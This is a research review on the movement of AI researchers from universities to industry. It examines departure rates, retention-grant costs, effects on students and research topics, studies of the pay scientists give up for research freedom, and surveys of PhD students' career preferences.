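The CRA survey also misses some departures because it has no category for professors on leave, and a department might not report someone as a loss while that person still holds a post there. If Gonzalez is right that most professors on leave at the laboratories will stay there, some of this year's moves won't appear in the survey for a year or two, when the professors resign.

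Departures are also concentrated. All 20 moves to non-academic jobs came from 14 units, so the great majority of departments lost nobody this way. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) cites an older bibliometric study which found that 25% of AI researchers at five top-ranked research institutions moved to industry. A typical state university loses professors mostly to retirement, but Berkeley and Stanford may well be losing people at a rate that alarms their professors.

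Companies seem to look specifically for people with a strong record in AI. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) found, in data on 150,000 computer science researchers, that publishing at AI conferences predicted moves to top technology firms more strongly than moves to academia. Conference papers are public, so companies can easily find the researchers universities would most like to keep.

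Low exit rates make retention grants an expensive way to prevent departures. Suppose a foundation gives three-year grants of $600,000 to 100 academics aged 40 or over, without knowing who has a company offer. At the 2021 exit rate, only about three of them would have left during those years without a grant. Even if the money persuaded all three to stay, the foundation would have spent nearly $20 million per departure prevented. The other 97 would have stayed anyway, so the grants could do more by changing what those academics work on.

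A funder could prevent more departures per grant by choosing people whom companies are trying to hire, but those people also have the best offers.

### Are young stars 100 times likelier to leave?

Sanders and Schneier wrote in *Nature* that young, highly cited researchers were 100 times more likely to move to industry. The figure compares researchers about five years into their careers whose work was among the most cited with researchers ten years in whose work received an average number of citations. Because the groups differ in both experience and citations, the figure doesn't show the effect of either alone. For example, if being earlier in a career made a move five times more likely and being highly cited made it 20 times more likely, the two together would make it 100 times more likely.

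The full text, which Schneier (2026) reposted as *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*, credits the figure to a model in *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (2025), by Roman Jurowetzki and colleagues. That paper's abstract gives no ratio and makes the more cautious claim that young, highly cited scholars from leading institutions are the most likely to move.

Sanders and Schneier describe a model based on nearly seven million papers, but *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), an inventory of research on scientific novelty, lists the same study as covering 1.7 million papers and 143,000 researchers. Both numbers could be correct if they refer to different stages of the analysis, such as all the papers by these researchers and only the ones about AI.

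A probability cannot exceed 100%, so the hundredfold claim can hold only if at most 1% of the average ten-year veterans leave each year. In the payroll data, 1.1% of AI researchers aged 40 or over left in 2021, and under-40s were about six times as likely to leave. The groups and definitions differ, so these figures do not disprove the claim, but they suggest that the ratio depends on a very low rate among the veterans. If 0.05% of the veterans left each year, a hundredfold ratio would mean that only 5% of the young stars did.

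The abstract and the payroll data both indicate that younger researchers leave more often. The hundredfold figure is unconfirmed, so it is not a reliable basis for a funder to estimate how many researchers a grant might keep.

### The effect on students

Even a few departures can do a lot of damage if each professor teaches many students. Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, identified 221 AI professors at North American universities who took industry jobs between 2004 and 2018, an average of about 15 a year, though the moves became more common towards the end. They found that students from the affected universities later created fewer AI start-ups and raised less money for them.

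Gofman and Jin compared universities that lost more AI professors with those that lost fewer, looking at the start-ups their students later founded. This comparison could mislead because professors do not leave at random. A university in decline might lose both its best professors and its most ambitious students, and a local downturn could hurt start-ups whether or not anyone left. Gofman and Jin present further evidence that such shocks to a city or university are unlikely to explain the result. The effect was significant for tenured professors, professors at top universities and specialists in deep learning, the method behind most recent progress in AI. They conclude that the most likely explanation is that students learned less about AI.

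A stronger objection is that a professor who joins Google may take students along or recommend them for jobs, and a student with a good salary there has less reason to start a company. That would also reduce the number of start-ups, even if the student had learned just as much. Strong demand for AI skills could have the same effect by drawing professors and students from the same departments at the same time.

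The start-up results also cannot show how many future alignment researchers are lost when a professor leaves, because founding a company takes money and a taste for risk as well as technical knowledge. But if students do learn less after a professor leaves, the loss is larger than that professor's own papers. A grant that keeps a good supervisor at a university could then be worth more than its effect on the supervisor's own research, particularly in alignment, a small field where a student may have few other people to learn from.

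## What researchers work on after they join firms

A researcher who leaves a university for a company may take up new questions or continue with the old ones. An alignment funder has more reason to worry when the questions change, for example if a company moves someone from interpretability to advertising.

Economists infer what scientists work on from published papers, because no database records scientists' daily work. They use the words in each paper's abstract, its references and the later papers that cite it.

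### Measuring topic, novelty and impact

*A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos, 2020) identified topics in AI papers from arXiv, a website where scientists post work before peer review. The team used software to group words that tended to appear in the same abstracts. One group included "revenue", "click" and "advertising", and another included "clinical", "patient" and "healthcare". The team then removed groups that were too generic or too small to interpret, which left more than 550 topics. Each paper was a mixture of these topics.

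A body of research is more diverse if it covers more topics, is spread more evenly across them or includes topics that have less in common. The Rao-Stirling index, one of three measures the team used, multiplies the shares of each pair of topics by the distance between them and adds up the results. Topics are far apart if they rarely occur in the same paper. Suppose a laboratory splits its work equally between image recognition and video recognition, which are 0.2 apart. Its score is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05. If it replaced video recognition with medical ethics, which is 0.8 away from image recognition, its score would rise to 0.20.

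Measures of novelty usually rely on a paper's references. *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (Liang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) looks at which conferences and journals appear together in a paper's reference list, and compares this with how often each pair would occur by chance. A paper counts as novel if its most unusual pairs are rare. One example is a paper that combined Bayesian statistics with neural networks to read chest X-rays. A paper with an unusual idea but ordinary references would therefore get a low score.

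The usual measure of impact is citations. Liang and colleagues counted the citations each paper received within five years and identified the top 10% of papers from each year. They also calculated a disruption index, which is 1 if none of the papers that cite a work also cite its references, which suggests that the work has replaced them, and −1 if all of them do.

### Company and university papers compared

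Klinger and colleagues took repeated random samples of 1,000 papers written after 2015, some with company authors and some without. The papers with company authors were less diverse on every measure. The table gives examples of topics that were more common in one group than in the other.

| More common with company authors | More common without them |
|---|---|
| Recommendation systems | Medical imaging |
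| Advertising | Healthcare |
| Efficient use of graphics processors | Epidemics |
| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) | Law and ethics |
| Inputs designed to fool AI models | Security of connected devices |

The difference was less clear when the team compared 188 organisations between 2018 and 2020 and adjusted for how much each one published. Companies scored lower on the Rao-Stirling index and on a measure of how evenly they spread their work, but only one of the six basic estimates (three versions of each measure) was statistically significant at the 5% level.

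Universities also differ a lot from one another. MIT, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and Stanford were among the narrowest organisations for their size and type, as were Google and Microsoft, though the estimates for single organisations are imprecise. A professor who moves from Stanford to Google may therefore be leaving a university that was already narrower than most. Because departures are concentrated at places like Stanford and Berkeley, the average gap between companies and universities probably overstates how much a typical move narrows a researcher's surroundings.

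AI research as a whole became much more diverse after 2012, but by two of the three measures its diversity stopped growing around 2017. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites other studies that also found AI research concentrating on a limited number of tasks and methods, especially in work by companies and their academic partners.

How much this matters depends partly on how many researchers work for companies. In 2023, Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson documented industry's growing role in hiring, computing and publishing, and *Towards Industrial Convergence* cites Ahmed and colleagues for the figure that 70% of new PhDs go straight into industry. Miserocchi and colleagues found that, among PhDs who had published at computer science conferences, the share working in academia three years after graduation fell from about 61% to 47% between 2005 and 2020. They also found that more than 45%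 of papers at AI conferences now have at least one author from industry.

Companies may also influence what academics study. In Klinger and colleagues' data, papers with company authors received an average of 26 citations, compared with 14 for other papers. Adjusting for topic reduced their advantage from about 2.5 times as many citations to 2.1 times, so working on popular topics explains only part of it. About 60% of the company papers also had a university author, so an academic can take up a company's questions without changing jobs.

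Liang and colleagues found that 2015 papers written entirely by company researchers were 74% more likely than purely academic ones to be among the most cited. Academic papers were more novel, and in 2020 their median novelty score was 2.8 times that of company papers. Adjusting for field, team size and team seniority reduced the companies' citation lead by about 30% and the universities' novelty lead by about 20%.

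The gap in novelty scores between robotics and language processing was more than twice the gap between universities and companies. A roboticist who switched to language models could therefore score much lower without doing less original work, whether or not they also changed employer.

### The same researchers before and after a move

These differences between the sectors could reflect who joins firms rather than how joining changes their work, so a better test is to follow the same people over time. Miserocchi and colleagues followed researchers who moved to Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft or IBM, and compared them with researchers who took tenure-track jobs.

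Five years after the move, the company group was publishing about 46% fewer AI papers and 65% fewer papers in other areas of computer science, relative to the academic group. For a researcher who had been writing two AI papers and two others each year, these reductions would leave about 1.1 AI papers and 0.7 others, raising AI's share of the total from 50% to 61%.

People who joined the companies published more AI papers that ranked in the top 10% by citations, but fewer such papers in other areas of computer science. Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that, because of moves to these companies, about 1,000 fewer AI papers and 2,000 fewer other computer science papers are made public each year. They are cautious about this estimate because researchers who joined companies had been increasing their output beforehand. The estimate is too high if the researchers did so to get hired, and too low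 if their output would have kept growing at a university.

This comparison separates AI from the rest of computer science but doesn't distinguish between AI topics. A researcher who switched from interpretability to improving chatbots would count as having stayed in the same field. The six companies don't include OpenAI or Anthropic, and most of the AI papers predate the rise of large language models.

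In their 2025 article *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, Roman Jurowetzki and colleagues used the publication database OpenAlex and found that researchers' work tended to become less novel and less influential after they joined industry. According to Miserocchi and colleagues, a 2021 paper by the same team found that citations rose only temporarily. Both findings can be true if a new employer brings extra attention at first and the effect later fades or reverses.

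Company papers get more citations even though the people who join companies lose influence. This is possible because those who move tend to be highly cited already. For example, someone whose papers averaged 40 citations at a university and 30 at a company would have lost influence, but would still be above the average for either group in Klinger and colleagues' data.

Some of the decline may have causes other than the job. Miserocchi and colleagues studied about 18,000 researchers who first submitted a paper to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference, between 2017 and 2020. They compared accepted authors with rejected authors who had similar backgrounds and reviewer scores. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of the six companies by 3 percentage points after one year, and by 4.5 to 6.7 points over the following two.

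Whether a borderline paper is accepted is partly luck, so companies hire some people just after a lucky success. On average, their later papers would do less well even if they had stayed in academia. In a study that compares impact before and after a move, this return to normal can look like an effect of working in industry.

### Safety topics and unpublished work

Among the topics Klinger and colleagues studied, companies paid more attention than others to inputs designed to fool AI models, which is part of robustness, and less to law and ethics. The lower attention to law and ethics fits Schneier's concern that the brain drain threatens universities' role as independent critics. One possible reason for the difference is that a company loses customers if attackers can fool its product, but gains little from a paper on whether the product should exist. If so, joining a company could be good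 for safety research on robustness but bad for safety research on law and ethics. The papers in the study only run to August 2020, before ChatGPT and the growth of today's frontier laboratories.

A count of recent safety papers would be a poor measure of how many people at a company work on safety. A company might have 20 safety researchers and 80 capabilities researchers, each of whom completes one project a year. If it publishes 80% of the safety projects and 10% of the capabilities projects, it releases 16 safety papers and 8 capabilities papers. Two thirds of its papers would then be about safety, although only a fifth of its researchers work on it. The count could also understate the number of safety researchers if they spend their time on internal monitoring tools that never appear in a paper.

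Companies have become more secretive. Semafor's 2024 article *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* reported that some AI researchers worried companies were revealing less about their achievements. Start-up founder Richard Socher told The Logic that publishing makes sense for a start-up only once it is profitable. If secrecy increased most for capabilities research, safety papers could become a larger share of published work even if no researcher changed topic.

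A company may also object to what a particular paper says. Klinger and colleagues cite a dispute in which Google opposed a paper on the risks of large language models and ultimately dismissed two of its leading ethics researchers, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell. They take this as evidence that companies have strong incentives to play down the weaknesses of their systems. Researchers who rely on publications cannot tell whether nobody at a company works on a topic or the company is holding back the results.

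A researcher may also publish little because the company gives them little to do. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Gotta Catch ’Em All* discusses a working paper by Shaolong Wu and Zefan Qian, who argue that large companies sometimes hire leading researchers mainly to keep them from competitors. The commentary quotes the economist Ronald Coase's warning that economists turn to monopoly to explain any business practice they do not understand. If Wu and Qian are right about even some cases, researchers publish fewer papers after a move partly because they do less research, not only because the company keeps their work secret.

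### Three causes of a topic change

Suppose Ana joins a company and switches from studying the cost of training language models to studying advertising. Her manager may have told her to. She may have taken the job because she was already interested in advertising. Or she may have found that the company has records of billions of clicks, which no university could give her.

These causes have different implications for a funder that wants Ana to keep her old topic. If the manager is responsible, a grant that keeps her at the university also protects her topic. If her interests had already changed, she would probably have dropped the topic even if she had stayed. If she moved for the data, a grant for data and computing could matter more to her than one that raises her salary.

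Comparisons of company and university papers, such as Klinger's and Liang's, cannot rule out any of the three. Klinger and colleagues call their analysis descriptive and suggest that future studies follow researchers who move into industry. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not account for moves and that most company scientists trained in academia.

Studies that follow people over time can show whether their work was already changing before they moved. Miserocchi and colleagues found that, before the move, future company researchers increased their output faster than future tenure-track professors, especially in AI. They may have become more interested in AI or written AI papers to attract recruiters, or the companies may have picked people whose AI output was rising. Whatever the reason, some of the shift towards AI came before the new employer could direct their work. As in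 the payroll study, a sudden change of mind could also explain some moves.

The ICLR decisions could in principle get around this problem, because luck with a borderline paper has nothing to do with a researcher's interests. One could compare what accepted and rejected authors worked on several years later. But acceptance may itself encourage people to stay with a topic, and it raises the share who join the large companies by only about five percentage points. If joining a company made half of those additional people drop their old topic, the share who dropped it would differ by just 2.5 percentage points between the two groups. Miserocchi and colleagues used the decisions to study job moves, but their results on later publications come from the weaker comparison over time.

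The effect of a manager's instructions is even harder to separate from that of better tools, because a new employee gets both at once. Joint projects provide a hint, since an academic can sometimes use a company's resources without working for it. Liang and colleagues treated a paper's first and last authors as its leaders. Joint papers resembled purely academic ones, with more novelty and fewer citations, when both leaders were academics, and resembled company research when both were from industry. This suggests that access to a company's tools does not by itself make academics work like company researchers, although a shared paper does not prove that the academics used the company's computers.

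Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI* argues that academics need public computing and data to work on cutting-edge projects. A funder that provided these resources could also learn how much they affect researchers' choice of topic. If it had too little computing time for all the good applicants, it could choose among them by lottery and compare what the winners and losers studied afterwards. If the winners shifted towards topics that companies favour, they would have done so without a company manager directing them.

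## Job-offer and wage studies of what scientists give up for research freedom

To estimate how much pay scientists would sacrifice for freedom in their research, economists compare jobs that offer more and less of it, or ask scientists what it would take for them to give some of it up. Payroll and publication records show only what researchers earned and wrote after a move.

The best-known estimate comes from *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern, 1999), a working paper on biologists looking for a permanent research job. Stern found that employers who let their scientists publish offered about 25% less pay.

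### Why a simple wage comparison misleads

Suppose Carla and Dev each have offers from two drug companies, one that allows publishing and one that forbids it. The secretive company offers Carla, the better scientist, $90,000 and Dev $60,000. The open company offers them 20% less, $72,000 and $48,000. If Carla takes the open job and Dev takes the secretive one, an economist who sees only the jobs they hold will find that the open company pays 20% more.

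Stern expected able scientists to end up in jobs that let them publish. The credit for a discovery goes mostly to whoever makes it first, so the right to publish is worth more to scientists who are often first. Employers also gain more from letting their best scientists publish, because outside researchers want to work with those scientists and share new results with them.

That last benefit can push wages up. In Stern's model, the open job's wage differs from the secretive job's by

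γ(φβ − α),

where γ (gamma) is the scientist's ability, α is the value the scientist puts on publishing, β is what publishing adds to the company's earnings, and φ (phi) is the share of that gain the scientist can bargain for. Take a scientist with γ equal to 1 who values publishing at $20,000. If publishing earns the company an extra $10,000 and the scientist gets half, the open job pays $15,000 less. The discount in this example understates what publishing is worth to the scientist by $5,000.

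### Comparing several offers to the same person

Stern controlled for differences in ability by comparing offers made to the same person. Between June 1998 and June 1999, he surveyed postdocs whose funding was about to run out at four American research institutions, visitors to two job fairs, and biologists who had posted their résumés online. The survey yielded details of 223 offers to 107 people. Excluding jobs outside research and people with only one offer left 166 offers to 66 people. The salary analysis used 123 of those offers, with an average salary of about $62,000.

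His basic equation is

ln(salary) = a + bP + error.

P is 1 if the job allows publishing and 0 if not. The constant a, called a fixed effect, differs from person to person. It accounts for anything that raises or lowers all of a person's offers, such as ability or reputation, so b depends only on differences between offers to the same person. In the example above, Carla's a is ln(90,000), Dev's is ln(60,000), and b is ln(0.8), or about −0.22, for both.

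The table gives Stern's estimates of b and the percentage difference in pay that each one implies.

| Comparison | b | Standard error | Pay where publishing is allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fixed effects | 0.03 | 0.18 | 3% higher |
| With fixed effects | −0.27 | 0.11 | 24% lower |
| Also adjusting for promotion prospects, bonus and stock options | −0.24 | 0.10 | 21% lower |
| Also adjusting for type of employer | −0.18 | 0.10 | 16% lower |
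| Same adjustments, non-academic jobs only | −0.14 | 0.08 | 13% lower |

The well-known 25% corresponds roughly to the second row. That row includes offers from universities and offers of further postdocs, which differ from company jobs in many ways besides the right to publish. The last row is a better guide to what a company saves by letting its scientists publish, although some of those offers probably came from hospitals. The 95% confidence interval for that row runs from 26% lower pay to 2% higher.

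The fixed effects varied a lot. A scientist at the 75th percentile could expect offers nearly 40% higher than the median scientist's, and one at the 25th percentile nearly 40% lower. Differences that large among people who all have PhDs could easily hide a 13% discount in a study that compares different people.

The 2004 journal version, also called *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, reports the same pattern in its abstract. Pay is lower at science-oriented employers, and this result holds for non-academic jobs but depends on the fixed effects. The abstract gives no percentage; the 25% figure comes from the working paper.

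### How much evidence the 25% rests on

Of the 116 offers for which Stern had an answer, about 91% allowed publishing and only ten or eleven forbade it. Scientists whose offers all allowed publishing contribute nothing to the estimate of b, so it depends on at most eleven people who had both kinds of offer. If a few of the employers that forbade publishing were in expensive cities, that alone could produce much of the discount.

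Other measures of freedom varied more across offers. Just under half of the offers let the biologist continue existing research projects, and these paid 22% less than other offers to the same person. Adjusting for type of employer, promotion prospects and stock options cut the difference to 10%, which was no longer statistically significant. Stern also asked the biologists to rate each employer's incentives to publish from 1 to 5. Among non-academic jobs, an employer with the top rating paid about 18% less than one with the bottom rating.

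When Stern put all the measures into one equation, permission to publish had little separate effect (6% lower pay, with a large margin of error). Permission to continue one's own projects was still associated with 16% lower pay. The 16% figure may be more useful to someone who wants researchers to change topic, because researchers can switch topics and still publish everything.

Biologists apparently did not have to accept less money to work with better equipment. Each extra point on a five-point scale for access to cutting-edge equipment went with a salary about 10% higher, though this pattern disappeared among non-academic jobs.

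Fixed effects cannot remove differences between the jobs, such as hours, location or job security. Stern also had to assume that open and secretive employers judge ability equally well. If open employers were better at judging ability, they might make fewer but more generous offers, and the discount would look smaller than it is.

Stern's figures measure what employers offered, not what scientists chose. An employer may offer 20% less because it expects candidates to accept, and then find that they don't. Stern argues that employers have no reason to make offers that nobody would take.

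### Asking scientists to name their price

Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, surveyed over 1,900 science and engineering PhD candidates who were about to enter the job market. Their earlier summary of the project, *The Price of Silence*, describes the method used with a first group of 1,400 life scientists. Each respondent gave a reservation wage, the lowest pay they would accept, for research jobs at companies that differed only in their publishing policies. If someone's reservation wage is $90,000 at a company that allows publishing and $100,000 at one that forbids it, that person's price for publishing is $10,000.

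Some candidates would not give up publishing for almost any amount of money. But among those most likely to look for research jobs in industry, over a third would give it up for nothing. Some seemed to see publishing as a burden, so a company might have to pay them extra to do it.

Candidates who cared more about recognition from their peers or contributing to society needed more pay to give up publishing. Those who cared more about money needed less, which makes sense because each extra dollar does more to make up for the loss.

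Candidates who considered themselves very able, or who trained at top institutions, wanted more money to give up publishing. They also expected higher pay than other candidates even at companies that allow it. Suppose an average candidate wants $90,000 with publishing and $95,000 without, while a very able one wants $110,000 and $135,000. Allowing publishing saves the company $25,000 on the able candidate, who still costs $20,000 more than the average one. A company that allows publishing therefore still has to pay the best candidates more than everyone else, but it would have to pay them even more if it banned publishing.

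*The Price of Silence* also concludes that a company can keep its research secret without paying much extra if it hires people who care little about publishing. Those people, however, tend to be less able.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

A secretive employer only has to pay enough to attract the least willing person it needs to hire. About 9% of the offers in Stern's sample forbade publishing, but over a third of Sauermann and Roach's industry-minded candidates would not have minded such a ban. If the two groups were similar, secretive companies could have filled every post with people who didn't care about publishing, and paid no premium.

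Several things could explain the premium Stern found. Employers may not know which candidates don't mind not publishing, so they offer everyone enough to satisfy someone more reluctant. Secretive companies may want especially able scientists, who ask for more. Many of Stern's biologists also had university offers and may have cared more about publishing than people set on a career in industry. Some of the premium could also be chance, because the data include so few secretive offers.

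The survey answers cost the respondents nothing, but they let Sauermann and Roach see how people's prices differed, while Stern's method produced one average.

Neither method fully separates a love of open science from an interest in future pay. Sauermann and Roach found in *Not All Scientists pay to be Scientists* (2011) that one reason scientists publish is to move to higher-paying jobs. Someone who accepts a low salary for that reason, like Ben in the earlier example, will either want more money later or leave. An employer that expects to save 25% permanently could lose that saving within a few years.

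### Comparing universities with companies

Balsmeier and Pellens (2016), in *How much does it cost to be a scientist?*, found an average pay gap of 28% between universities and industry, which narrowed to 13% once they accounted for self-selection and differences in personal characteristics. Differences between the people in each sector therefore explained more than half of the original gap, so treating all 28% as the price of academic freedom would more than double the estimate.

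Even the remaining 13% covers every difference between the sectors, including job security, teaching and colleagues. Balsmeier and Pellens also estimated what academics would earn in the other sector. The estimated wage was higher for those who spent more time on development (turning knowledge into products) and lower for those who spent more time on research. An academic whose work is already close to a product therefore gives up more pay by staying than the average suggests.

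Their correction does not justify simply halving the pay gap in AI. In the payroll data, people who left for industry had earned less beforehand than those who changed university, yet companies also pursue researchers with strong publication records. Differences in who leaves could make the raw gap in AI too large at one career stage and too small at another.

Working conditions in academia and industry also differ less than theory tends to assume. *Twins or Strangers?* (Sauermann and Stephan, 2010) used a 2003 US government survey of 5,018 PhD scientists, excluding postdocs, who did research in the life or physical sciences. Scientists in both sectors answered the same questions.

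| | Industry | Academia |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly did basic research | 6% | 70% |
| Very satisfied with their independence | 51% | 78% |
| Considered independence very important | 61% | 81% |
| Published at least one paper in five years | 62% | 92% |
| Average number of papers in five years | 3.5 | 12 |
| Applied for at least one patent in five years | 50% | 16% |

Industry paid about $25,000 a year more, but Sauermann and Stephan did not find that individual scientists with less independence earned more, as they should have if the money compensated them for lost independence. Pay and independence were either unrelated or rose slightly together, because senior people such as managers and tenured professors tend to have more of both. Carla and Dev illustrate the same problem. Sauermann and Stephan concluded that measuring the trade-off would take a different kind of data.

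Satisfaction is also an imperfect measure of freedom because it depends on what scientists expect. A company scientist who never expected to choose projects may be very satisfied with a little independence, while a professor may resent having to apply for grants. And because the survey was taken at only one time, company scientists may attach less importance to independence simply because people who care less about it are more likely to take company jobs.

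Within academia, researchers outside the tenure track, many of whom work in someone else's laboratory, were much less satisfied with their independence than tenured and tenure-track professors. Sauermann and Stephan note that funders often have their own agendas and prefer applicants with a record in the same area, which makes it harder for academics to change topic. A researcher who leaves a grant-funded staff post for a company may lose little freedom.

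The amount of pay scientists give up can also change over a career. Agarwal and Ohyama (2012) combined a model of how scientists and employers match with one of how people invest in skills over their working lives. In the model, physical capital, such as laboratory equipment, is one reason scientists' earnings diverge, and they found support for the model's predictions in US data from 1995 to 2006. If the gap widens with experience, comparing starting salaries, as Stern did, understates the total pay lost by choosing the lower-paid job.

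### Applying the estimates to AI researchers

None of these studies focuses on machine learning researchers, and the AI job market differs from the market for biologists in the 1990s in ways that affect the numbers, such as how open companies are. In Sauermann and Stephan's data, 71% of life scientists in industry had published in the previous five years, compared with 54% of physical scientists. They warn against generalising from the life sciences to other fields.

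The size of the pay gap matters even more. In the simple model from the theory section, θ is the value of a job's non-pay features, so Stern's coefficient of −0.27 means that the right to publish is worth a θ of 0.27. Someone with that θ and a university salary of $131,000 would turn down a company offer of up to about $172,000. At the top of the estimate's 95% confidence interval, the limit would be about $213,000. Ana would need a θ of 1.12 to refuse $400,000.

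A university offers more than the right to publish, so Ana's θ could well be higher than 0.27. As a rough check, Stern's combined equation implies that a job that allowed publishing, let the biologist continue existing projects and had the strongest incentives to publish paid about 35% less than one at the other extreme on all three. That gives a θ of 0.43 and a limit of about $201,000, only half of Ana's offer. For her to turn the offer down, tenure and the chance to supervise students would have to be worth more to her than those three features combined.

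Stern's results also don't settle whether scientists give up a percentage of pay or a fixed sum for research freedom, since he reports that his findings hold whether he measures pay in logarithms or in dollars. A 24% discount on a $70,000 job is about $17,000. On a $400,000 job, the discount would be about $95,000 if the percentage stayed the same, but still $17,000 if the dollar amount did.

Limited computing power makes university jobs less attractive to many AI researchers. The biologists in Stern's study could often get good equipment and the right to publish from the same employer. An AI researcher who turns down a frontier laboratory may give up access to its computers as well as its salary, and has to value freedom enough to make up for both.

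Career stage also matters. Stern's biologists were 34 on average and did not yet have a permanent job, and Sauermann and Roach's respondents had not finished their PhDs. A tenured 50-year-old professor has already chosen academia once and may be willing to give up far more pay than Stern's average biologist, though a company with enough money can focus on recruiting professors who are not willing to.

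Later work by Roach and Sauermann examines why talented people turn down technology companies like Amazon and Google for riskier start-ups that pay less. ESMT Berlin's *Talented scientists and engineers join technology startups for love of the job* attributes this choice to the work itself. This suggests that biologists are not the only ones willing to accept lower pay for more attractive work, but start-up employees often receive equity, which a university or a grant cannot offer.

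## Surveys of PhD students' preferences between university and industry careers

Studies of job offers cover scientists who are about to take a job, when many have already chosen a sector. Surveys of PhD students show how preferences between sectors form, and how many students still want to be professors by the time a company or funder approaches them.

### Wanting a job and expecting to get one

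Suppose a PhD student wants to be a professor but thinks she has little chance of getting a post. On a survey, she may answer "industry" when asked which career she expects to have, but she will answer "academia" when asked which she would like. A grant that paid for a university post could keep her in academia, but it wouldn't keep a classmate who doesn't want to be a professor.

Many surveys ask a single question that doesn't show how strongly students prefer one career over another. UCOP's *CGS Career Pathways Student Survey 2019 Responses* (2019), from the University of California's central office, reports that 51% of its PhD students named a tenure-track post as their ultimate career goal and 24% wanted a non-academic job. Some of the 51% might have been almost as happy at a company.

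Sauermann and Roach (2012), in *Science PhD Career Preferences*, asked students to put job availability aside and rate each career from 1 (extremely unattractive) to 5 (extremely attractive). A student could give a professorship and a company job the same rating. Sauermann and Roach preferred ratings to data on the jobs people took because, when university posts are scarce, some people who join companies would rather have stayed in academia. However, students may exaggerate their interest in academia if they think it is the respectable answer.

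### Who prefers industry

In *A taste for science?*, Roach and Sauermann (2010) surveyed more than 400 science and engineering PhD students. Those who preferred industry cared less about independence, publishing, peer recognition and basic research than those who preferred universities. They cared more about salary and access to resources, and were more interested in work close to a product.

Companies therefore attract many people who care little about academic freedom, which helps explain why over a third of the industry-minded students in the study of stated prices would stop publishing without extra pay. Some students may also care less about publishing because they have already decided to join a company.

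### How many lose interest in a faculty career

Sauermann and Roach (2012) surveyed 4,109 PhD students in the life sciences, chemistry and physics at 39 large US research universities. Students near the end of the PhD were less likely than those near the start to give a faculty research career their highest rating, alone or tied with another career. The shares were 50% of late-stage students and 57% of early-stage students in the life sciences, 32% and 45% in chemistry, and 53% and 60% in physics.

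The early and late students were different people, so their views might have differed from the beginning. Sauermann and Roach therefore also asked the late students to recall how certain they had been, when they started the PhD, that they wanted each career. In the life sciences, a faculty research career had stopped being the top choice for 18.3% of these students and become the top choice for 8.7%. The net fall was under 10 percentage points, but 27% had changed their minds. Some of this change may come from the wording, since students recalled how certain they had been about a career but rated how attractive it was now. But people often remember their old opinions as closer to their present ones than they were, which would hide some real changes.

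By the same comparison, the share of students giving the top rating rose most for government research, by 5 to 13 percentage points depending on the field. In informal interviews, students mentioned job security, access to funding and the chance to do fairly academic research. However, students early and late in their PhDs rated government jobs about equally, so the increase may partly reflect students misremembering their earlier preferences. A real increase would be good news for government AI institutes.

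Roach and Sauermann (2017), in *The declining interest in an academic career*, avoided the memory problem by asking the same people the same question twice. In 2013 they resurveyed 854 students who had answered the original survey in 2010, in the first or second year of a PhD. This study included engineering and computer science. The table counts students as interested if they rated a faculty research career 4 or 5.

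| Field | Students | Interested in 2010 | Still interested in 2013 | Lost interest | Gained interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 87 | 80% | 65% | 15% | 8% |
| Engineering | 193 | 76% | 52% | 24% | 6% |
| Physics | 154 | 92% | 66% | 26% | 4% |
| Life sciences | 313 | 83% | 59% | 25% | 4% |
| Chemistry | 107 | 60% | 30% | 30% | 8% |
| All | 854 | 80% | 55% | 25% | 5% |

The average rating fell from 4.3 to 2.2 among students who lost interest and barely changed among those who stayed interested.

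Computer scientists lost interest least often, which is surprising given how many of them join companies. But the 15% is only about 13 people, so the true figure could easily be 8% or 22%. The second survey also took place in 2013, when the pay gap in AI was much smaller than it is now.

### Why they lose interest

Students might give up on a faculty career because posts are scarce, they dislike the daily work of a professor, or their interests have changed. Roach and Sauermann compared how the two groups' answers changed over the three years.

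| | Stayed interested: 2010 | 2013 | Lost interest: 2010 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average estimate of a PhD's chance of a faculty post | 49% | 34% | 49% | 29% |
| Thought research funding was readily available | 38% | 15% | 36% | 15% |
| Interested in basic research | 92% | 92% | 87% | 53% |
| Considered freedom to choose projects important | 92% | 88% | 86% | 61% |
| Interested in commercialising research | 42% | 38% | 44% | 55% |
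| Considered pay important | 79% | 80% | 78% | 80% |

Both groups became much more pessimistic about jobs and funding, so pessimism does not explain why only one of them lost interest. Roach and Sauermann also found no clear link between pessimism and loss of interest after adjusting for other factors, though their estimates are too imprecise to exclude a modest one. Students were also told to ignore job availability when answering, so the link should be weak if they followed that instruction. Scarce posts can still push people like Elena out of universities without changing what they want.

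The large differences are in basic research and freedom, which suggests that students' interests changed. Roach and Sauermann acknowledge that the direction of cause is uncertain here too, because students who decide to leave for another reason may then tell themselves that freedom never mattered much. Students who stayed interested in an academic career also came to think more highly of their research ability, while those who lost interest did not, even though the two groups' publication counts grew by similar amounts.

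The survey provides less evidence about dislike of academic work. Roach and Sauermann suggest that students may discover how much time professors spend raising money and running laboratories, but they did not ask how students felt about those tasks.

Pay mattered equally to both groups in both years. The question measures how much students care about pay, not how much companies offer, so this result doesn't show that money had no effect. A student who cares no more about pay than before may still leave if the offer doubles. In 2013, students who put more weight on pay rated faculty careers lower, other things equal.

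### The role of advisers

In the survey for Sauermann and Roach's 2012 paper, students in all three fields reported that their laboratory or department encouraged faculty research careers far more strongly than any other career, even in chemistry, where industry jobs are common. Few felt discouraged from joining a company.

*The Changing Landscape of Doctoral Education in Science, Technology, Engineering, and Mathematics* reports that only 33.8% of students ranked a research career above teaching and non-academic careers, but 78.9% thought their adviser would rank it that way for them.

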